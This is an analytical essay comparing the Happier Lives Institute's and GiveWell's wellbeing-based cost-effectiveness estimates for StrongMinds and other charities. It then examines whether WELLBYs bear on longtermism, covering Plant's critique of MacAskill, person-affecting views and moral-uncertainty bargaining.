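GiveWell also thought HLI's figures had implausible consequences. They implied that a course of therapy was worth more to someone than $1,000 in cash, and that treating 19 women did as much good as preventing the death of a child under five. It would take 137 women on GiveWell's figures.

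HLI replied that GiveWell had cut the benefit per patient by 83%, from 10.5 WELLBYs to 1.8, largely on intuition. It accepted only 5% of that cut as clearly supported by evidence, thought another 45% reasonable in principle but uncertain in size, and rejected the rest. Some of its objections were good. For example, GiveWell had assumed that life satisfaction varies less among depressed people, but HLI checked four datasets and found that it varies slightly more. Plant added that GiveWell had shrunk the estimate enormously by multiplying several modest discounts together. This is true, but HLI had also multiplied uncertain numbers to reach its own high figure.

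### What HLI's revisions conceded

The Happier Lives Institute's next analysis, in November 2023, estimated that StrongMinds produced 30 WELLBYs per $1,000. Its 2024 analysis, *The wellbeing cost effectiveness of StrongMinds and Friendship Bench*, raised this to 40, about five times the figure for cash. This time, the researchers dropped studies with a high risk of bias, removed extreme results and averaged several corrections for publication bias.

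HLI now estimates that treating one person through StrongMinds produces 1.8 WELLBYs, including the effects on their household, which is the same figure GiveWell gave in 2023. HLI had called only a small part of GiveWell's 83% cut well supported, but within two years its own methods had produced a cut of the same size. The two organisations reached this figure by different methods, so the match doesn't show that each of GiveWell's discounts was right. The remaining gap, 40 WELLBYs per $1,000 against 17, comes from the cost per patient, which is $45 in HLI's estimate and $105 in GiveWell's.

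The revision also removes one of the consequences that GiveWell found implausible. HLI now values a $1,000 cash transfer at 9.2 WELLBYs, five times as much as a course of therapy, so therapy does more good per dollar only because it costs much less.

### The trial in Kampala

The only randomised trial of StrongMinds' programme that HLI uses had disappointing results. *Therapy, Mental Health, and Human Capital Accumulation among Adolescents in Uganda* (Baird, Ozler and colleagues, 2024) studied girls aged 13 to 19 at risk of depression. StrongMinds trained the young women who ran local girls' clubs to lead the therapy groups, which met for 14 weeks in late 2019. According to J-PAL's *The Impact of Group-based Therapy and Cash Transfers*, the researchers assigned 106 clubs, with 1,919 girls, to therapy, therapy followed by $69 in cash, or neither.

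A year later, 18.4% of the girls in the comparison group had little or no depression, and the share was 5.4 percentage points higher among those offered therapy. By spring 2022 the difference had disappeared. The programme cost about $916 for each case of depression it averted. Girls offered both therapy and cash did worse than those offered therapy alone, perhaps because the pandemic began just as the money arrived and they had to spend it on their families' needs instead of their own plans.

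HLI combines this trial with its meta-analysis but doesn't give the trial most of the weight, because StrongMinds had never before treated girls who were out of school, used youth mentors or worked through a partner organisation, and Uganda then closed its schools for 22 months. HLI also regards the girls' poor attendance as untypical of StrongMinds. But StrongMinds now delivers therapy entirely through partners, volunteers, teachers and health workers instead of its own staff, so the trial has become more relevant in that respect.

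Other evidence on how long the effects of therapy last is mixed. Baird and colleagues note that an intensive programme for depressed mothers in Pakistan still had effects after seven years, while peer-led versions in South Asia had none after three or four. They also describe a Kenyan trial that compared a light form of therapy with a large cash transfer among similar poor households. Cash improved people's psychological wellbeing in the short run and therapy did not, even among those who began with poor mental health. Because the households were similar, differences in how people use wellbeing scales should matter little to this result, though the trial tested a different programme from StrongMinds'.

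The Happier Lives Institute's *Our Top Charities are still on top* (2025) reports that StrongMinds has run a pilot and is raising money for a full randomised trial. HLI describes the lack of a relevant trial as a core uncertainty in its estimate.

### HLI's current rankings

The Happier Lives Institute's *Charity evaluations* gives these figures for its top and promising charities, with GiveDirectly as the benchmark:

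| Charity | Programme | WELLBYs per $1,000 | HLI's view of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure Earth | Campaign against lead in cosmetics, Ghana | 105 | Low quality |
| Taimaka | Treatment of malnourished children, Nigeria | 66–68 | Low quality |
| Friendship Bench | One-to-one therapy, Zimbabwe | 49 | Low to moderate quality |
| StrongMinds | Group therapy, Uganda and Zambia | 40 | Low to moderate quality |
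| GiveDirectly | Cash transfers | 7.6 | Large and high-quality |

The charities with the highest estimates have the weakest evidence. HLI therefore lists Pure Earth and Taimaka as "promising" and only the two therapy charities as "top". It says its estimates usually fall when it looks more closely.

StrongMinds' estimated cost-effectiveness could rise, since its cost per patient fell to $23 in 2024. HLI calculates that at $20 per patient the charity would produce 90 WELLBYs per $1,000. This assumes that the cheaper therapy, delivered by other organisations, works as well as before.

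Friendship Bench costs donors even less, $16.50 per patient, for a gain of 0.8 WELLBYs. Giving What We Can, which advises donors on which evaluators to trust, raised doubts about that gain in *GWWC's 2025 evaluations of evaluators* (2025), because many clients attend few sessions and the charity's own monitoring shows much smaller effects than the meta-analysis predicts. The Happier Lives Institute (HLI)'s *Main Shamiri Report 2025* (2026) gives more reason to trust such predictions. For Shamiri, a charity that offers therapy in Kenyan schools, two trials of the programme implied a gain of 0.79 WELLBYs per student, close to the 0.88 that HLI predicted from evidence on therapy in general. The charity's before-and-after data gave 0.56.

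HLI has changed its position on nets. It made AMF a second top charity in 2023, the year it reduced its estimate for StrongMinds to 30 WELLBYs. A comment on *Talking through depression* quotes HLI's figures for nets at the time as 56 WELLBYs per $1,000 on deprivationism and 29 on TRIA. HLI no longer recommends AMF. Giving What We Can reworked HLI's model of AMF using the assumptions HLI had made for Taimaka, and nets scored about the same as the top charities, largely because of benefits to people's quality of life. HLI agreed that its assumptions were inconsistent but thought the evidence for those benefits too indirect. Giving What We Can decided not to rely on HLI yet, calling this an unusually difficult decision.

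The method gives its clearest results when the differences are very large. *Giving to others* (Plant, McGuire and colleagues, 2025), a chapter of the *World Happiness Report*, collected WELLBY estimates for 24 charities. A WELLBY cost $9 through Pure Earth, $25 through StrongMinds, $132 through GiveDirectly and more than $3,500 through a British mental health project. The sample is small and unrepresentative, and the Happier Lives Institute (HLI) produced 14 of the estimates. A reviewer for The Unjournal suspected HLI of optimism, since its estimates of cost-effectiveness were much higher than other evaluators'. HLI (2025) answered that it looks for the best charities in poor countries, while the others mostly assess British ones. The errors in scale use described earlier would not account for a gap of more than a hundredfold, but they could much more easily account for therapy's fivefold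 lead over cash.

### The estimates and the measure

Most of the dispute over StrongMinds has been about the effects of therapy, and using a different unit would not settle it. GiveWell repeated its comparison using DALYs and found that StrongMinds was about 20% as cost-effective as nets, compared with 24% using WELLBYs. It also praised the wellbeing approach as an independent check on its moral weights that can change with new evidence.

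One of GiveWell's discounts does raise a question about the measure, because GiveWell took 10% off the benefit on the grounds that relief from depression may not bring an equal gain in life satisfaction. HLI thinks depression scores are closer to happiness than life satisfaction is, so it would give depression scores more weight if the two measures diverged. GiveWell, as HLI understands it, cares more about life satisfaction. Better trials could show how far the measures diverge, but not which matters more.

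Other funders have been slow to adopt WELLBYs. Peter Hickman told The Unjournal's workshop that Coefficient Giving had no standard value for a unit of wellbeing and was willing to admit this was "a blind spot". Coefficient Giving compares grants by valuing one averted DALY as highly as giving $100,000 to people who earn $50,000 a year.

Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their giving, has gone further. Its head of research, Matt Lerner, said his team converts WELLBYs into doublings of income, lives saved and DALYs. Where the team suspects DALYs understate a problem, as with dental pain, it uses wellbeing data directly. Lerner said his team's estimates differ from HLI's by a factor of five at most, which is small compared with the differences across philanthropy. He also said his staff don't have enough time to make careful wellbeing estimates.

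Hickman noted that the workshop had not discussed how bad death is. He thought this was probably the main question in deciding whether Coefficient Giving should fund programmes that make people happier or programmes that save lives.

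## Does the measure count against longtermism?

When Plant launched HLI, a reader named Max Daniel asked why the announcement left out population ethics. Daniel thought that reducing the risk of human extinction might be among the cheapest ways of increasing wellbeing, because it would allow many more happy people to live. Plant replied that he was sympathetic to person-affecting views but unsure of them, and that not all of HLI's supporters shared them. The staff had considered saying that they preferred making people happy to creating more happy people, but thought this would confuse most readers.

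Daniel then made a more general argument. Suppose we can do a lot to change how many people will ever live, for instance by reducing particular extinction risks. On the total view, such work probably does more good than anything aimed at wellbeing today, whatever wellbeing is and however we measure it. Accepting the total view would therefore "screen off" questions about measurement. Plant called this a sensible conclusion. He wrote that a new account of what is good could change people's priorities, but probably not those of someone who accepts the total view and some plausible empirical assumptions. Daniel acknowledged that the argument wasn't decisive, since someone might doubt that we can affect extinction risk so much.

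The Happier Lives Institute (HLI) does not appear to have published a WELLBY estimate for any work on existential risk. *HLI's 2023-4 research agenda* lists therapy, cash transfers, bednets and deworming as the programmes HLI had evaluated, and longtermism as a topic for theoretical research. HLI's current list of recommended and promising charities includes none that works on extinction. There is therefore no WELLBY ranking of therapy against such work.

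### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows what an estimate would depend on. Suppose that spending $1 billion lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a million. Suppose also that the 8 billion people now alive have 40 years left on average, at 3.5 points above the neutral point. Extinction would cost them:

8 billion people × 40 years × 3.5 points = 1.12 trillion WELLBYs

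Lowering the risk by one in a million is worth a millionth of that, or 1.12 million WELLBYs. This comes to about 1 WELLBY per $1,000, compared with HLI's figures of 7.6 for cash transfers and 40 for StrongMinds. Other assumptions give very different results:

| Whose wellbeing counts | Cut in extinction risk | WELLBYs per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| People alive now | 1 in a million | 1 |
| People alive now, plus 100 billion future people who live 70 years each | 1 in a million | 26 |
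| People alive now | 1 in 10,000 | 112 |
| 8 billion people at any time for the next million years | 1 in a million | 28,000 |
| 8 billion people at any time for the next million years | 1 in a billion | 28 |

Happiness surveys can't settle most of this. Whether future people count is a question of population ethics. The size of the cut in extinction risk matters just as much, and it is a guess about what money can achieve against dangers such as pandemics or AI. If the cut is one in 10,000, extinction work beats every charity HLI has ranked, even if only people alive now count. It would match StrongMinds if the cut were about one in 28,000.

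Surveys do help to estimate how far the average life is above neutral, which the figures in the table assume is 3.5 points. If the gap is only half a point, every figure falls to a seventh of its size. If the average life is below neutral, preventing extinction does harm. The estimate for therapy stays the same, because moving someone from 4 to 5 is a gain of one point wherever the neutral point lies.

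Errors in the wellbeing data affect the ranking only when the figures are close. If StrongMinds' true figure were 20 instead of 40, it would fall behind the 26 in the second row. No plausible error would close the gap between 40 and 28,000, which is Daniel's point about the total view. But if the same money cuts the risk by only one in a billion, the 28,000 drops to 28, so a totalist who is pessimistic enough about reducing the risk could still prefer therapy.

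### If death is no loss

The example assumes that people lose something by dying. Plant has said he is sympathetic to Epicureanism, which denies this, though he is not certain of it. On that view, the 40 years that each living person would lose don't count, and the rows for people alive now fall to roughly zero. Only the fear and pain before the end would count, since nobody would survive to grieve. An Epicurean could still count future people, but it would be odd to see value in giving new people years of happiness and none in giving existing people more.

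A critic objected that Plant's reasoning would also make murder harmless to the victim. Plant accepted that death isn't bad for the person who dies, however it happens. But he argued that people think killing someone with a month to live is as wrong as killing someone with ten years left, so their objection must be to the act of killing and not to the lost wellbeing. This may explain why murder is wrong, but it gives no reason to prevent deaths that nobody causes, such as those from an asteroid impact.

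### Plant's review of MacAskill

William MacAskill's *What We Owe The Future* (2022) rests the case for longtermism on three premises: future people count, there could be lots of them, and we can make their lives go better. In *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future* (2023), Plant finds the case unpersuasive and raises four objections. The longtermist blogger Jack Malde wrote a long reply. Plant answered that he had only 1,500 words and had meant to give the other side of a one-sided book, not to refute longtermism.

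Plant objects that MacAskill's premises don't show that the far future is a key moral priority. Philosophers also count, there could be many of them, and we can make their lives go better, but it doesn't follow that helping philosophers is a key moral priority. MacAskill would need to compare the far future with other causes, such as global poverty. Malde thought this might be a fair criticism of the book but not of longtermism, and recalled MacAskill saying elsewhere that the right share of resources was an open question. Plant is right that the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises. Longtermists can make the comparison, but they have to assume something about who counts and how far money can reduce the risk.

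### Whether possible people count

MacAskill compares distance in time with distance in space. If a child cuts herself on glass that a hiker dropped, it makes no difference whether this happens next week or in a century. Plant replies that people on the other side of the world exist whatever we do, while almost everyone in the far future is hypothetical. If humanity dies out, none of them will exist. He asks whether anyone can harm James Bond, a fictional character. He thinks a more accurate premise would have been that hypothetical people count, and that readers might have questioned it.

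Plant has given a fuller argument elsewhere. He finds it plausible that an outcome can be better only if it is better for someone. He also thinks that existing can't be better for a person than never existing, because the comparison requires the person to exist in both cases. Similarly, it makes no sense to say that the Eiffel Tower is taller than nothing, since nothing has no height. If both claims are true, creating a happy person doesn't make the world better.

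Malde doubted that many philosophers accept this. He added that few people would think it neutral to create someone certain to spend their whole life in agony. Plant said that person-affecting views were far more popular than the total view in the seminars he attended, and that arguments should count for more than polls. He has since discussed a case like Malde's. If he were sure that only people who will exist anyway count, he would call a world with one extra miserable person as good as the same world without them. He judges it worse only because he gives some weight to possible people.

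The total view has its own well-known difficulty, the repugnant conclusion, which is that a large enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living is better than a smaller population of very happy people. MacAskill and 28 other philosophers signed a statement that implying this conclusion is not a decisive reason to reject a theory. Plant objects that MacAskill tells general readers his premises aren't particularly controversial, even though many philosophers still reject the total view.

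### Bad futures and the non-identity problem

Malde's best reply is that longtermists want to do more than prevent extinction. Some existential risks would leave people alive in a bad world, such as one ruled by an authoritarian state that used powerful AI to stay in control. Someone who sees no value in creating happy people can still want whoever exists to live well. Malde therefore thought work on climate change, better institutions and safe AI would remain important on person-affecting views, and he quoted MacAskill making a similar point in the book.

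Plant answered that longtermists mostly try to prevent existential risks so that many happy generations can exist, and that a person-affecting view removes much of the reason to do so. He also appealed to the non-identity problem. Who is born depends on exactly when their parents conceive, so almost any policy changes who will exist later. Suppose a policy causes Bob to be born instead of Angela, and Bob is happier than Angela would have been. The policy hasn't made Bob better off, since he wouldn't exist without it, and it hasn't harmed Angela, since she never exists. In his review, Plant concludes that MacAskill's third premise seems false, because we can't make the lives of people in the far future go better, only cause different people to exist.

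Malde countered with an example in which someone buries millions of landmines set to explode in 200 years. Burying them changes who will be born, so as long as the victims' lives are worth living overall, none of them is worse off than they would otherwise have been. By Plant's reasoning, this seems to harm no one. Malde concluded that we should judge futures by how much wellbeing they contain, whoever has it. Plant knows that philosophers usually treat such cases as decisive against person-affecting views, but suspects they have been too quick to do so.

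Plant had mentioned a middle position to Daniel in 2019, the wide person-affecting view. On this view, it is good to improve the lives of whoever will exist, just as parents can want the best for their future child without knowing which child it will be. This explains what is wrong with the landmines and supports the work on Malde's list, but it gives no reason to prevent extinction for the sake of people who would otherwise never be born. Person-affecting views therefore weaken the case for preventing extinction much more than the case for improving the future, unless someone holds the strict version, which counts only people who will exist whatever we do.

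### Influence over a million years

MacAskill values a long-term change by how significant it is, how long it lasts and whether it would have happened anyway. His longest example is the abolition of slavery, which he thinks might never have happened without the early abolitionists. Plant finds this hard to believe, because in other rights movements many people had the same ideas at around the same time. Even if the abolitionists ended slavery 300 years early, that is a small part of a million years. Plant also suspects wishful thinking, because people always believe their own time is special, and MacAskill himself has argued against the idea that ours is the pivotal one.

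Malde objected that Plant didn't engage with the book's arguments about abolition. He also said that people now have the means to destroy or nearly destroy humanity, and that a community is trying to influence the far future, both of which are new. If the pivotal time comes later, longtermists could save money and build a movement until then.

Plant's doubts are more convincing about changing values or institutions than about extinction. Extinction would be permanent, and humanity can't have gone extinct before, so the lack of precedents is weak evidence. But we still don't know how much a donation lowers the risk. A million-year future also requires humanity to survive every later danger, so preventing one catastrophe doesn't secure all the wellbeing in the fourth row of the table.

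### Reasons that don't depend on future people

Plant's last objection is that longtermism may not change our priorities much. MacAskill recommends working on AI, pandemics and war, which people already have reason to care about. GPT-4 came out between the book and the review, and Plant remarks that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work, "now seems a very present concern". Malde replied that a longtermist society would look very different from ours, with nearly all machine-learning researchers working on AI safety. Both could be right, because longtermists might agree with others on what to work on but want to spend far more on it. Cutting the risk by one in 10,000 is worth 112 WELLBYs per $1,000 if only people alive now count, and about 2,600 if 100 billion future people are included.

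The sooner dangerous AI arrives, the more of the people it threatens are already alive. If it arrives soon, reducing the danger can be a priority even without considering future people.

In its research agenda, the Happier Lives Institute also says that making people happier now might help the long-term future, because happier people might be kinder and start fewer wars. Malde pointed out that preventing pandemics helps both present and future people by averting catastrophes in our lifetimes. The argument about happiness needs several further claims, which would have to hold in rich countries because those are the ones that could cause an existential catastrophe. Plant suspected that the argument would fail on closer inspection.

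### Dividing resources between moral views

Since Plant isn't certain of any view in population ethics, he also needs a theory of how to act under moral uncertainty. *Wheeling and dealing*, his early paper on this for the Happier Lives Institute, describes a donor who is 60% confident in the total view and 40% confident in a person-affecting view. The person-affecting view makes global poverty the priority, while the total view favours existential risk, because on that view money does hundreds of times more good there than against poverty.

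On the leading theory, the donor should maximise expected choiceworthiness, which means scoring each option on each moral view and weighting the scores by confidence in the view. Suppose that work on existential risk scores 300 on the total view and 0 on the other, while poverty relief scores 1 on both. Existential risk wins by 180 to 1. If the donor were only 1% confident in the total view, it would still win by 3 to 1. Plant calls this fanatical, because the donor would give all the money on the basis of a view they almost entirely reject. The method also needs a common scale for different moral theories, and philosophers disagree about whether there is one.

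In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) defend an alternative called Moral Marketplace Theory. The donor imagines a representative for each moral view and gives each a share of the budget equal to the donor's confidence in that view. The representatives can spend their shares as they like or make deals with each other. Plant's donor would give 60% to existential risk and 40% to poverty, because neither representative can offer the other anything better.

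Deals become useful when two views work against each other. In one of the paper's examples, Jane is evenly divided between total utilitarianism and anti-natalism, the view that creating people is gravely wrong. One representative would fund fertility treatment and the other contraception, and their efforts would cancel out. Both see some value in malaria nets. If f, c and m are the shares of Jane's money that go to fertility, contraception and malaria, the two views score her choices as follows:

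Total utilitarianism: 10f − 10c + 3m

Anti-natalism: −10f + 10c + 3m

Without a deal, half the money goes to fertility and half to contraception, and both scores are 0. If all the money goes to nets, both scores are 3. The theory selects the deal with the highest product of the two gains, a rule known as the Nash bargaining solution. Here the highest product is 3 × 3 = 9, so Jane funds nets.

Multiplying all of one view's scores by ten makes every product ten times as large, so the same deal still has the largest product. This is how the theory avoids fanaticism, but it also means that the longtermist share can stay the same whether the future holds 100 billion people or 100 trillion. MacAskill and other defenders of expected choiceworthiness reply that the standard theory of decisions under factual uncertainty is just as fanatical. Plant thinks moral uncertainty may differ from factual uncertainty.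 It may be reasonable to take a one-in-a-million chance of saving a billion lives, because the lives certainly have value. But it seems a mistake to spend the same money converting someone to a religion that has a one-in-a-million chance of being true, even if a conversion would then be worth a billion lives, since the conversion almost certainly has no value.

Bargaining can leave a cause with nothing. Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt describe Jenny, who must choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give $1 million to homeless people or to reducing extinction risk. She is evenly divided between total utilitarianism, on which the donation matters most, and common-sense morality, on which not killing matters most. If the theories' representatives bargain over both choices together, she kills nobody and gives the whole $1 million to reducing extinction risk. If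 they take each choice separately, they have nothing to trade. Kaczmarek and colleagues think Jenny should treat the choices together because she can decide on both at once.

### The Cross-Cause Fund

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, launched its Cross-Cause Fund in May 2026. The fund divides donations among global health, animal welfare and global catastrophic risks, including risks from AI. Its staff argue that giving everything to one cause would require extreme confidence about moral weights, risk and the effects of our actions.

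Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* explains that staff assign a credence to each of several worldviews and score every fund under each. They then use six methods to turn the scores into allocations, and take a weighted average of the results. A worldview can discount effects far in the future, so the model can account for doubts like Plant's about long-term influence.

In comments in 2026, Plant said that the model uses his theory, the Moral Marketplace, under the name "proportional allocation", and that Rethink Priorities had made a toy model practical. The theory can be only part of the procedure, since the methods also include maximising expected choiceworthiness. Plant criticised the model for including only 14 moral theories. He thinks one could build about 6,000 by combining positions in different ethical debates, and that the results may depend on how the staff divide up the theories.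 He also criticised the omission of HLI's fund, which he took to imply no credence in the idea that human wellbeing consists in happiness. Rethink Priorities attributes many omissions to limited capacity and plans to vet a group of mental-health funders.

Moral Marketplace Theory tends to give each cause a share because it divides money among moral views according to the donor's confidence in them, regardless of how much each view claims is at stake. Plant gives some weight to possible people, so under this theory he can't simply "sit this one out", as he put it in his review. In the Happier Lives Institute paper, he accepted that even people with little enthusiasm for longtermism may have to give it some of their resources. His doubts about influencing the far future could still reduce that share. A representative of the total view who shared those doubts might spend the money on people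 alive today, and could then use HLI's estimates.
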